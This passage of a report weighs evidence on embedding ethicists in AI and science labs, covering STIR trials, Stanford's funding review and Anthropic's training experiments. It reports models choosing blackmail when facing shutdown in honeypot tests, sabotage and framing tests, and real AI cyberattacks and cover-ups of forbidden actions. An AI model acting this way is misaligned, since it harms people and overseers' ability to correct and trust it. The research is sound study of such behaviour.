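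The study also has limited data on how non-technical employees used Claude Code. Fixing errors made up 51.5% of their use, and data science 12.7%. These employees were evidently doing technical work, but shares of use don't show how many people tried, how often they succeeded or whether any of them worked on ethics. The survey and interviews covered only engineers and researchers. Responses were not anonymous, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply.

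More than half of those surveyed said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work. They preferred to give Claude tasks whose results they could check easily. One security engineer described a solution Claude proposed as "really smart in the dangerous way", because only an experienced person would have noticed what was wrong with it. Anthropic also describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need programming skills to check Claude's work but may lose those skills by relying on it. Philosophers may never have learned to program, which would make Claude's work hard for them to check.

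Agents have improved a good deal since then. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how they are changing the company's research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the report's main estimate, that in October agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so the increase could reflect better choices about what to hand over as well as better models.

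*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models. An ethicist's typical project, such as writing a test, running it on two models and plotting the answers, is probably closer to the easier tasks. OpenAI did not report a success rate for such projects.

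The nearest comparison may be with scientists who know their subject well but have little training in software. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) describes how such researchers used agents to modernise their tools. In one case, an agent rewrote a genetics program, which cut the time for one calculation from 1,610 seconds to 27 and reduced errors. But The Decoder notes that across these projects agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and often presented faulty code with full confidence. The geneticists could check the new program against an established one, but someone who writes the first test of whether a chatbot isolates lonely people has nothing to compare it with.

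The psychologist can still check some of the agent's work by hand. For example, an agent might write a program that counts how often the chatbot suggests contacting another person. If the program wrongly counts "you can always talk to me", she will notice when she reads 50 of the answers it marked, probably sooner than an engineer would. If it skips conversations above a certain length without reporting this, she may never find out, and those could matter most. An engineer might catch this by reviewing the program for half an hour. She still needs his help, but much less than if he had to write the program.

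No published study tests this directly with humanities-trained staff. OpenAI's figures cover its whole research organisation and don't separate people by training. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyses over half a million messages from 1,819 academics who used ChatGPT, but none of the seven fields it compares is in the humanities. A company could fill the gap cheaply by asking ethicists and engineers to build the same evaluation with an agent, then having experienced engineers check the results for errors without knowing who built each one.

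Agents may also change how much ethicists and engineers talk. Anthropic's staff reported asking Claude many questions they used to ask colleagues. At OpenAI, several teams that held office hours to help researchers with technical problems saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them. An ethicist can now ask an agent a basic question without feeling that she is wasting an engineer's time. But advocates of embedding value those conversations partly because each person learns what the other is worried about, and an engineer doesn't learn that an ethicist has doubts about his filter when she asks an agent instead. If the office hours disappear, the people least able to judge an agent's answer will also have fewer places to check it.

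### From skill to budgets and permissions

If agents take over much of the programming, a researcher's progress depends more on how many agents she can afford. The Rundown AI reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Over 250 working days, the October rate comes to $600,000 a year, which is more than most ethicists earn. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower than the list price, and someone who runs occasional tests needs far less than someone who trains models all day. Even so, a manager who once approved only an ethicist's salary may now also have to approve a budget for her agents.

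Researchers seem to value access to the most advanced agents highly. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of this access, and the median answer was 40%. If managers actually make that trade, they will probably first cut the colleagues whose contribution is hardest to measure.

Ethics staff will also compete with AI agents for chips. In the July week when safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research compute, AI-driven research and development used about 12%. The two shares may overlap, since agents also do safety research. OpenAI expects compute to limit research more as agents remove other bottlenecks, so each refused request for compute would hold back a researcher's work more.

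An AI agent doesn't solve the problem of permissions, because a company that bars a psychologist from an unreleased model will also bar an agent working for her, and may be stricter with the agent. After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI tightened controls on the environments where its agents run and monitored them more closely. A researcher who could once have had an engineer's help for an afternoon may now need a security review before her agent can open the same files.

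Some of these barriers are easy to remove. Without delaying a product, a company can let ethics staff read the training code, send them samples of filtered data and reserve a small amount of compute for their tests. Anthropic has discussed reserving compute for safety work in general. Given what happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team, staff offered such a reserve would be wise to ask for a specific number of chip-hours per quarter and a named person, other than the head of research, to whom they can appeal.

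## Trials of embedded humanists in laboratories

An embedded ethicist may have compute, access to the code and friendly colleagues, and still not influence what her team builds. Researchers have studied this problem for much longer in science laboratories than in AI companies. Most of their trials used Erik Fisher's method, socio-technical integration research (STIR). Smolka and Fisher put the number of studies at more than 80, in more than 20 countries.

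### How a STIR study works

An embedded humanist, often a doctoral student in philosophy or a social science, joins a laboratory for about 12 weeks. She watches experiments, goes to meetings and talks regularly with a few of the scientists. Each conversation is about a decision the scientist is facing, such as which material to use or whether to repeat a test. The humanist asks questions but normally doesn't promote her own views, and the scientist decides whether to change anything.

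The pair record the decision on a sheet divided into four boxes. *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)* (Stavrianakis, 2015) defines the boxes as Fisher taught them to Stavrianakis and other researchers in a later project. An opportunity is a situation that calls for a decision. Considerations are the factors that affect it, such as cost, safety or a supervisor's wishes. Alternatives are the available options, and the outcome is what the scientist chooses to do. The pair fill in new sheets as the research goes on.

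Scientists often deny at first that they make decisions. The project's annual report, *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012), describes a laboratory director who told the political scientist Shannon Conley, "We don't really make decisions around here." After filling in the boxes with her, one of the scientists there concluded, "I guess this really is a decision!"

The humanist then looks for three stages in her notes. In "de facto modulation", societal factors already influence the work, usually without anyone remarking on them. In "reflexive modulation", the scientist becomes aware of those factors and of his own part in them. In "deliberate modulation", he changes what he does, says or plans as a result. Fisher calls the whole process "midstream modulation" because it takes place after a funder has approved the research and before regulators deal with the results. The timing argument for embedding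 concerns this same period.

"Societal" here covers pollution and public opinion, but also teamwork and relations with a supervisor, so a scientist can reach the third stage by organising their team better. Two studies that report deliberate change may therefore have produced very different changes. People who do this work haven't settled what counts as good integration either. A workshop programme from KIT, a technical university in Karlsruhe, lists it among the questions for discussion.

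### The catalyst

Fisher developed the method during 33 months in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. The case he later used to teach it began when a doctoral student in nanotechnology remarked that a material in his experiments, a catalyst, was "messy". The laboratory's director had designed the experiment and specified that catalyst. Fisher and the student discussed the problem for several weeks, and their grid would have looked roughly like this:

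| Box | The catalyst case |
|---|---|
| Opportunity | The catalyst is messy, so the student has to decide whether to go on using it. |
| Considerations | The director's design specifies it. It may contaminate things and is a problem to dispose of. The experiment has to work. |
| Alternatives | Keep the catalyst, or look for another. |
| Outcome | The student switches to a catalyst that suits the experiment better and does less harm to the environment. |

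In the first stage, the mess and the director's instructions were already affecting the student's work. In the second, he became aware of the concerns about contamination and disposal, and in the third, he replaced the catalyst. According to Stavrianakis, the change also opened a new line of inquiry for the whole laboratory.

The change of catalyst is better evidence than a change in attitude would be, because other people can verify it. The case also shows that a junior researcher can sometimes change a plan that seemed fixed. But the student disliked the old catalyst before the discussions began, and the new one was better for his experiment. It is impossible to tell whether he would have switched for environmental reasons alone, or whether the mess would have led him to switch without the discussions.

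### Five researchers at DSM

Results from universities might not hold in a company, because doctoral students don't have to sell anything. Phelps and Fisher (2011), in *Legislating the Laboratory?*, studied a firm that made nanomaterials. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012), in *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry*, followed with a more detailed study at DSM, a Dutch health, nutrition and materials company with more than 22,000 employees. They describe five researchers working on the same project, which aimed to make a chemical component with micro-organisms and renewable raw materials instead of petroleum.

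Steven Flipse was the embedded humanist. Between October 2009 and early 2010 he interviewed each researcher ten times, roughly once a week, with a longer set of questions before and after. The team transcribed 20 of the about 60 hours of recordings. Earlier users of the grid had looked at each decision from a technical and a social perspective. Flipse and his co-authors added an economic one, because a company's researchers can't ignore its business.

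The lead geneticist's answers changed the most. In the first interview he said he had met no ethical issues in the past year, although his job was to modify organisms genetically. Three months later he readily named objections to genetic modification and described making a greener process as social work. The quality-control researcher, who at first couldn't name an ethical, legal or social aspect of the project, later mentioned its ecological effects. The other three changed their answers less. One had been unsure whether sustainability was a goal of the project and became sure. Another had said in his first interview that the product was meant to be green, and later added details about waste and carbon dioxide. The last had thought the project leader decided the direction of the research and came to see it as a joint effort.

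The geneticist also provides the most detailed example of changed behaviour. DSM's business department had stopped him from presenting a poster about his work at a conference. He thought other scientists deserved to hear about it and might have useful advice, but while talking to Flipse he also began to consider the company's position in the market. He decided to lobby for permission, and by the last interview he had it. He now argued that DSM needed to convince customers that its process was greener than a rival one.

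This is a modest result, and Flipse may have caused it more directly than the method calls for, because he also discussed the matter with the executives and the team leader. The geneticist had already wanted to speak at a conference, and he learned which argument would persuade his managers.

One of the other researchers organised a symposium on communicating results, including sustainability results. Two looked for better arguments to persuade colleagues or managers to adopt a method or machine they favoured. The quality-control researcher concluded that an independent body should check the sustainability calculations, and DSM already arranged such checks. Flipse and colleagues describe no change to the micro-organism or the production process resulting from the interviews.

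Flipse and colleagues also asked the five researchers whether the conversations were part of their work. At the start, four called them something extra and the fifth called them part of his work. By the end, Flipse and colleagues counted all five as considering them part of the job, although the fifth now said only that they "could be", and probably not for everybody. One researcher said that the conversations had saved him time elsewhere.

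Flipse and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers may have learned to give answers that would please Flipse, who conducted the interviews and helped to interpret them. They also acknowledge that nobody checked whether the researchers went back to their old habits after he left. DSM's managers agreed that individuals had benefited, but had hoped for a clearer advantage to the company. Flipse and colleagues therefore proposed linking social and ethical aspects to the performance indicators companies use to judge their projects. That might keep managers interested, but it would also favour the concerns that are good for business.

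### Lab coats and a mouse gene

In *What happens in the Lab*, Schuurbiers (2011) used the method with doctoral students in molecular biology, first at Delft in the Netherlands and then at Arizona State University. He worked closely with two students at each university and spent eight to twelve hours a week in their laboratories.

His clearest success concerned safety. He noticed that researchers who wore gloves to protect against a harmful chemical would open a cupboard without taking a glove off. When he mentioned this at a laboratory meeting, it started an argument about safety rules in general, and within days several people were wearing their lab coats again. One of them had been meaning to do so for some time but had expected colleagues to find it odd. The outsider's remark made an existing rule socially easier to follow.

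Schuurbiers calls this first-order learning, in which people get better at what they already aim to do. He was more interested in second-order learning, in which they examine their aims and assumptions. For example, the students argued that nobody can predict which research will be useful, so funders shouldn't demand social relevance. Schuurbiers then asked how a funder with limited money should choose between two projects. The students saw that any answer would require judging usefulness, which they had just said was impossible.

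In another conversation, a Delft student explained why he had chosen a mouse gene over a human one for his micro-organism. He had discussed the technical reasons with his supervisors, but hadn't told them that he also felt uneasy about putting "a piece of human" into a microbe. The conversation brought out a moral reason that would otherwise have stayed private, but it didn't change the choice, which he had already made.

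Fisher himself had doubts about this evidence. Stavrianakis reports that when Schuurbiers presented his examples at a workshop in 2010, Fisher said he saw no second-order learning in them and asked what consequences the conversations had had. Fisher added that he had found the written version convincing, and in their 2012 report he and Guston describe the same findings as significant. The disagreement is about what an embedded humanist is for. Most of what Schuurbiers valued was a by-product if only changes in practice count, but if reflection counts by itself, it is hard to say what would show that a study had failed.

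Schuurbiers also came closer than the others to using a comparison group. Four more students from the same research groups served as "controls" and gave interviews only at the beginning and end. But he says almost nothing about how their answers changed, and they were not well separated from the other four. Any controls who attended the meeting about gloves and lab coats heard the same remarks as everyone else there.

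### Thirty coordinated studies

Fisher recruited ten doctoral students, including Schuurbiers, Conley and Stavrianakis, for a project funded by the US National Science Foundation. Each was to study two laboratories in similar fields but different places. With additional researchers, the project grew to 30 studies in 13 countries. According to Fisher's final report, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, 93% of the studies found that scientists had come to see their work differently, 83% recorded more discussion of values, and 66% recorded practical changes.

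The social scientists were free to ignore the grid, and some did. Fisher used this to compare the studies, and his percentages work out as follows:

| Use of the grid | Studies | Studies with practical changes |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

This pattern is too strong to be a coincidence, but the grid may not be the cause. The social scientists chose whether to use it, and it is easier to meet weekly with scientists who are curious and have time to talk. Such scientists are also more likely to change something. Record-keeping may explain part of the difference too, since someone who keeps dated records of decisions is more likely to notice that a plan changed and can show when it did.

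The changes varied widely. In one laboratory, a researcher dismissed a conversation about throwing away nanomaterials as "a waste of time", but soon afterwards he stopped putting them in the municipal rubbish and called a meeting on whether to treat them as hazardous waste. The group couldn't decide. Another researcher was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates, which bears directly on what people might swallow when they eat. After finding none during the wash cycle, he switched to the drying cycle, an idea that had come up while he was filling in the grid, and got much more revealing results. Other changes benefited only the research. For example, one laboratory cut almost 15 hours from a treatment process.

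Fisher wanted to disprove the idea that social scientists slow research down, and these examples help him do so. They also make the 66% harder to interpret, since the figure counts safer waste disposal and faster experiments together.

None of these studies followed a comparable laboratory without a humanist. In the ten students' pairs, both laboratories had one. Doctoral students change their experiments and learn to explain them better over 12 weeks whether or not anyone interviews them, so without a comparison laboratory, nobody can tell which changes the humanist caused. The person who tried to bring about a change also usually judged whether it had occurred.

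There is very little information about which changes lasted. A year and a half after Schuurbiers left Arizona, the laboratory's director said that some had "stuck" and others had not. He thought the lasting ones were connected with what the student wanted from his own research. This is one man's impression, but it fits the cases of the catalyst and the conference talk, where the scientist also got something he wanted.

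### Two cases in which little changed

Stavrianakis did one of his studies in Basel, where he took out a blank grid more than a hundred times. A researcher he calls Giovanni was developing a way to produce an ingredient for an antibiotic against drug-resistant infections. Giovanni already knew that the main obstacle was how few pharmaceutical companies invest in antibiotics. Under "alternatives", he suggested making enough of the drug to interest a pharmaceutical company, or approaching cosmetics companies, because the drug also worked against acne. Stavrianakis typed up the sheet and gave him a copy, hoping he would think further about it. About a week later, Giovanni said a large pharmaceutical company had hired him.

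The two men had used the grid correctly, but nothing in it required either of them to ask whether an acne treatment was an acceptable substitute for a drug against resistant infections. Stavrianakis concludes that the method made him a mirror for the scientists' reasoning and left no room for his own. He had worked with Rabinow and Bennett, whose collaboration at SynBERC ended badly, so he may have expected more from collaboration than Fisher's method promises. His case also raises a question about Fisher's figures. If Basel was among the 11 studies with frequent use of the grid, somebody must have recorded a practical change there, but Stavrianakis's article doesn't mention one.

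Frost, Braun and Kropp later tried to be less neutral. For *Between sustainability commitments and anticipated market requirements* (2022), they worked with architecture and construction researchers who had committed themselves to sustainability, and used a modified form of STIR to question whether commercial aims had to come first. Smolka and Fisher class the study as an example of "STIR 2.0", in which the humanist may raise values that the scientists haven't mentioned. Here, the values came from the scientists' own research programme.

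Even so, the researchers kept treating a marketable result as the condition for achieving anything else. Frost and colleagues identify two patterns in the researchers' arguments: "lack-of-agency", where they said the decision wasn't theirs, and "reconciliation-after-all", where they said sustainability and the market would turn out to be compatible. Both arguments can be true, since a building method that can't be sold won't save any carbon, and a single researcher can't change what builders will pay for. But someone who accepts both has no reason to change a decision, however often a humanist asks about it.

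Smolka and Fisher think such studies are useful because they reveal obstacles. That is fair, as long as people also count these studies when judging whether the method works.

### What might carry over to AI companies

Smolka and Fisher mention no STIR study at an AI company in their 2024 survey of the method. Trying one would take about an hour of an engineer's time each week. At the invented chatbot company, the psychologist could use the grid to discuss the reward for long conversations. The opportunity would be the next round of post-training, when an engineer has to set the strength of that reward. The considerations would include how users rate the chatbot and what happens to a lonely man who talks to it all night. The psychologist and the engineer might list three alternatives: keep the reward, reduce it for everyone, or remove it when a user seems distressed. They could then test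 these alternatives instead of arguing about loneliness in general.

Raising awareness of ethics would achieve less at an AI company than in the laboratories. A geneticist in 2009 could say that he had met no ethical issues in a year, but few people who train chatbots could say so now. In the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, most people with experience of AI development said they knew the main ethics principles. A trial at an AI company should therefore measure changes in what engineers do and give little weight to what they have learned to say about ethics.

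The laboratory results also suggest which decisions would change. Embedded humanists did best when the scientist could act on his own and the better choice also helped his research. Some decisions about AI models meet both conditions, such as repairing a filter that removes useful text. Reducing the reward for long conversations probably doesn't, because the company might lose users and the engineer would need a manager's approval. He could truthfully say that the decision wasn't his, and the humanist, whom Schuurbiers describes as a guest dependent on her hosts, would be in no position to insist.

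A permanent employee's position is different. Dutch research funders supported Flipse, and he could leave after a few months whatever DSM thought of him. Viseu's laboratory paid her, and she stayed for three years and had a much worse experience. But someone who stays can return to a decision she lost the first time and find out whether a change has lasted.

A clear advantage of testing the method at AI companies is that researchers could look for effects in the model itself, without having to rely on what engineers said in interviews. At the pace of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, a 12-week stay would usually include a new version of the model, so researchers could put the same questions to it before and after. They would still need a similar team without a humanist for comparison, because many people contribute to each update.

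The method also assumes that a person makes the decisions and can talk about them. That was true of the student with the messy catalyst, but AI agents now do a good deal of the research at companies like OpenAI. If an engineer gives an agent a task that would have taken him three hours, he may not know which alternatives it rejected. A humanist could still discuss the instructions he gave it, or go through the agent's records with him if she had permission to see them.

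## Evidence that embedded roles change AI systems

Apparently nobody has published a comparison of AI models built with and without an embedded ethicist. Researchers have studied some of the steps by which such a job could have effects, but most have stopped well short of measuring the effects themselves.

An embedded role benefits the public only if four things happen. The researcher has to produce something the team can use, such as guidance, a test or an objection, the team has to use it, the system has to behave differently as a result, and people have to be better off because of the change. At the invented chatbot company, the psychologist joins the post-training team and writes examples in which the chatbot encourages people to contact a friend. Engineers add them to the training mix, and the next version gives this advice more often. The man who has lost his job phones his sister and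 feels less alone.

Any of these steps can fail. In the US medical AI programmes that had to include ethics work, one team planned a community council to advise on how to collect data. The council couldn't meet for a year because it had no budget, and data collection had already begun. At the last step, the chatbot might mention friends so often that lonely users feel brushed off and stop confiding in it. If each of the four steps succeeded seven times in ten, independently of the others, only about one placement in four would help anyone (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24). The success rate is invented, but the calculation illustrates why success at an early step is weak evidence of success at the last.

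Most research on embedding examines only whether the team used the researcher's work. The STIR studies recorded changes in experiments and laboratory habits, and some Google teams copied their workshop objectives into planning documents. Lange and colleagues also mention the Toolbox Project, whose organisers lead discussions between researchers from different disciplines about the assumptions behind their work. Participants reported that they communicated better afterwards, but better communication does not necessarily change the system a team builds.

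### From written values to a model's behaviour

The step from a written statement of values to a model's behaviour is the best measured, because a company can train copies of a model on different texts and give them all the same test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. A year earlier, the company had reported that models from across the industry, including its own, sometimes chose blackmail in fictional scenarios where an engineer was about to shut them down.

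Kutasov and colleagues used three tests of this kind, which they call honeypots. Each gives the model a chance to achieve its goal unethically, by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved properly, but this helped surprisingly little.

They then changed how they produced the examples by giving Claude extra instructions while it wrote the assistant's responses, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to work within society's rules. They deleted these instructions before training. The new responses more often explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, while the old ones had tended to ignore the temptation.

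Finally, they tried conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. The model has no goal of its own in these conversations and takes no action, so they look very different from the honeypots. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests. Tokens are the word fragments that a model processes.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
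| None | 22% |
| Honeypot scenarios with good behaviour, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypot scenarios with ethical reasons, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Honeypot scenarios with ethical reasons, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much honeypot data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Training on the honeypots carried over less well to new situations. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on them, it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on the honeypots.

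In another group of experiments, Kutasov and colleagues used the constitution more directly. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution, written in the style of ordinary pre-training text, and on stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it a small amount of general chat training. The best mixture reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The starting rate was higher than in the other experiments because it covers only the blackmail test, and presumably also because these models had received little other safety training.

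About 12,000 of the stories showed an AI with what Kutasov and colleagues call good "mental health", for example setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these stories to the documents cut blackmail and other misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure that the psychological content mattered, and think any stories about kind, ethical AIs might work as well, so planning such stories may not require a psychologist.

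In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents also lasted through later training with rewards. In a related study, *Model Spec Midtraining*, summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teaching models the content of their specification improved how they generalised from later alignment training.

### Whether the authors' place mattered

These results should encourage philosophers who write such texts, since a document can evidently change how a model acts in situations it doesn't mention. One detail also suggests that the constitution itself helped reduce misbehaviour. To produce the advice data, Claude reread each conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. But they removed the rewriting and the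 constitution together, so they can't tell how much the constitution's wording contributed.

None of the experiments varied who wrote the constitution or where in the company those people worked. Askell and colleagues list "several Claude models" among the constitution's authors, and Claude also wrote most of the training examples. The most effective extra instructions for the honeypot responses were three sentences of plain moral advice, which a thoughtful engineer could have written.

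Amanda Askell is an author of both Anthropic's constitution and *Teaching Claude Why*, so at least one person who wrote the values also worked with the people who tested them. Advocates of embedding would expect that to help. To test whether it does, a company could ask a philosopher on the training team, a philosopher outside it and an engineer to write guidance on the same subject. It could then train a copy of the model on each version and have people compare the results without knowing who wrote the guidance.

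Jack Lindsey, a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is less optimistic about this kind of training. Seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, he wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also listed recent misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Some of the Claude models involved had presumably had this training, because Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards.

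The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues chose to write about techniques that had worked surprisingly well, and they too found that the most obvious kind of training generalized poorly. Lindsey seems to have been describing the usual result. A constitution may therefore influence a model in unfamiliar situations, but its author can't count on that.

Lindsey's assessment doesn't settle where the authors should work either, because a text may generalise poorly whether its author works alongside the engineers or at a university. But it does make checking what the model learned and revising the text more important, and an author with access to the model could do that faster.

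It is also getting harder to check whether a model has absorbed a value or has merely recognised what the test requires. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A philosopher who reads such a model's answers may not be able to tell which has happened.

The engineers in the honeypot experiments were fictional, so no real person was helped or harmed. The clinicians' ratings of OpenAI's retrained model came closer to real use, but the clinicians were judging text, so their ratings don't measure what happened to users.

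### What changed in medical AI and robotics

The seven health projects at the Technical University of Munich are better evidence about the role itself, because each had embedded ethicists or social scientists. Willem and colleagues give examples of what their work produced:

| Project | Main result of the ethics work | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| METHAD, advice on moral dilemmas in hospitals | Extra categories, such as quality of life after treatment | The software |
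| Responsible Robotics, a care robot | Requirements for a data recorder | The design |
| DR-AI, diagnosis from skin and X-ray images | A document explaining a model's uses and limits | Information for other developers |
| MedAIcine, medical imaging | Evidence that X-ray models were worse for old women | Knowledge of a fault |
| NEUROTECH, brain implants and sensors | A case for plans covering the end of a trial | Possibly patients' later care |
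| BIOMAP, skin disease | Interviews to inform policy recommendations | Possibly policy |
| INTERVENE, genetic risk scores | Advice on ethical issues | The project's discussions |

METHAD is the only case here that clearly shows a change in what working software takes into account. But its ethicist helped create the system and choose its moral framework, which is closer to inventing a product than to joining engineers who already have one.

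The DR-AI document is a model card, a standard summary of what a model is for, where people shouldn't use it and how well it works for different groups. The embedded researchers ran workshops where the team discussed these questions, and the team published the card with a paper. The card could help a later developer avoid applying the model to the wrong patients, but the model still makes the same errors.

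In NEUROTECH, embedded researchers studied the relationship between neuroscientists and patients with brain implants. They found that people did not fully understand what would happen when a trial ended, including who would maintain an implant afterwards. They concluded that trials needed exit plans and identified who should help write them. Such plans, if hospitals adopt them, could benefit patients more than a slightly more accurate algorithm would, but a study that measured only software would not detect this benefit.

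The robot project also produced ideas that may not have changed the robots. In focus groups, nursing students suggested ways of setting up the robots that the engineers hadn't considered. At the Lego workshop, engineers and nurses agreed on a framework for responsible robotics. Willem and colleagues say this framework guided the later work, but they don't say which design decisions it changed.

All these examples come from the embedded researchers themselves, who had no similar projects without ethicists for comparison and didn't measure whether patients were better off. This partly reflects their aims. McLennan and colleagues wanted embedded ethics to anticipate, identify and address ethical issues together with developers, which a team could do without anyone testing the finished product.

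Other long-running efforts leave the same gap in the evidence. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, a 2026 paper on technology for older people, notes that the Center for Neurotechnology had a dedicated ethics team for ten years. It credits experiences like this with establishing the ideal of an ethicist as a full member of the development team. Ten years is long enough to learn how to work together, but that experience doesn't show that the devices improved.

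Ethicists who are not embedded also report changes. *Research Ethics Consultation* describes a Stanford service that scientists could consult about new biomedical research, which led to changes in study design. A capable ethicist and a willing audience might therefore have been enough to produce the changes in Munich without embedding. However, the Stanford group found that consultants needed to understand scientific methods, which embedding would help them learn.

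### A review that controls the money

Stanford has also tried to influence research through its funding. The Ethics and Society Review, set up in 2020, examines proposals for grants from the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, without placing anyone in the research teams. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist who co-chairs the review, told the institute that "we have one point of leverage", which is when researchers apply for internal funding.

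In the process that Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe in *ESR*, applicants set out the risks their project poses to society, the principles researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and how their own design applies the principles. The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund and passes them to the review, where at least two members of a panel read each one. The panel has included anthropologists, philosophers, historians, doctors and computer scientists. It approves some proposals immediately and asks other applicants to respond to its concerns, sometimes more than once. The institute releases the money only after the process is complete. The panel can recommend rejection, but the institute makes the final decision.

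In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from ten of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every project.

Researchers on one large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers and whether the training data would represent a wide range of students. It also pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled might concentrate on those who were likely to stay anyway. The researchers promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, which would directly constrain the system if they kept the promise. They also promised to test the tutors with diverse groups and to consult experts on educational equity throughout the project.

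Another project was developing sensors to detect stress at work, which employers could use for surveillance. When the panel asked for specific safeguards, the researchers mostly described how they would protect data during the study. The panel eventually accepted their commitment to explain in every paper what the design's privacy protections were and why they mattered. This might influence other developers, but it wouldn't stop an employer from misusing the sensors.

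Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the small projects, and 23 of 35 replied. Of those, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. The figure was 67% among researchers whom the panel had asked to respond, so about half of the others also reported an influence. Writing the statement may have made them think before any ethicist read it, which would support the view that ethics should be every engineer's job. If none of the 12 who didn't reply to the survey had changed anything, the overall share would fall to about 38%.

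These are researchers' opinions of a process that had just approved their funding. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they had not measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few applicants had chosen the grant programme because of the review. They planned to use each project's annual grant report to check whether researchers kept their promises, but the first-year results came too early for that.

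By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, involving over 250 researchers and $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). In one proposal, researchers wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Examples in the review's instructions helped them realise that someone could use the same algorithm to develop poisons. They offered to publicise its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted more. The researchers consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily went back to the panel. The review team then developed a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

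Requiring a statement may not be enough unless someone can reject a weak one. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes an experiment in which nanoscientists had to submit a register of risks with their applications to EPSRC, a British research funder. Most listed fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety. Some of Stanford's first applicants also wrote about the safety of study participants, which another board already covers, or argued that harm was unlikely. Stanford's panel questioned applicants who had misunderstood and changed its instructions to require specific remedies.

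The review has some advantages over an embedded ethicist. Panel members give their first comments anonymously, to protect relations with colleagues, and a researcher who ignores them may lose a grant. But the panel sees the project before engineers make most of the small technical choices, and it can't see whether an engineer drops a promised safeguard a year later. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach a similar review to other resources, such as permission to hire. Access to compute would be another obvious resource to attach it to.

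### Why cause and effect are hard to establish

Stanford made its review compulsory partly to reach researchers who would never volunteer. Most evidence on embedding comes from willing teams, which may have been more careful to begin with. A company with more requests than ethicists could correct for this by assigning them by lottery. If 12 teams asked for an ethicist and six were available, it could compare the six teams that got one with the six that had to wait. All 12 would be equally willing, but the results wouldn't apply to teams that had never asked.

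Comparing companies is harder because leaders who worry about harm will probably hire more ethicists, but may also run more tests, pay outside clinicians and delay more releases. If their chatbot treats distressed users better than a competitor's, any of these could be the reason. A company may also hire ethicists after a scandal, which would bias the comparison the other way by linking ethicists with worse products. Statistical methods can't easily separate these explanations because so few companies build the largest models.

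Successive versions of one company's model are easier to compare. But if the invented chatbot suggests friends more often after the psychologist arrives, the cause could be her examples or a new base model that is better at conversation. The engineers could check by training a copy without her examples, much as Kutasov and colleagues did with the steps in their advice data. That would test the effect of her examples, but not whether she needed to be on the team to write them. In the US medical AI programmes, one data scientist led his project's ethics work through hackathons without an embedded ethicist, and he thought everyone involved became more willing to speak up for their values.

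An ethicist may also succeed without producing a measurable result. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 100,000, and the psychologist's work halves that rate. A test of 1,000 conversations would almost certainly find no dangerous answers from either version. In ten million real conversations, the company would expect about 100 dangerous answers from the old version and 50 from the new one, so it could detect the improvement if it had a reliable way to find them. It still wouldn't know how many people had been harmed. If the psychologist had persuaded the team to abandon a feature at the planning stage, there would be no conversations to compare, and the only evidence would be a dated record of what the team had planned, what she objected to and what the team did next.

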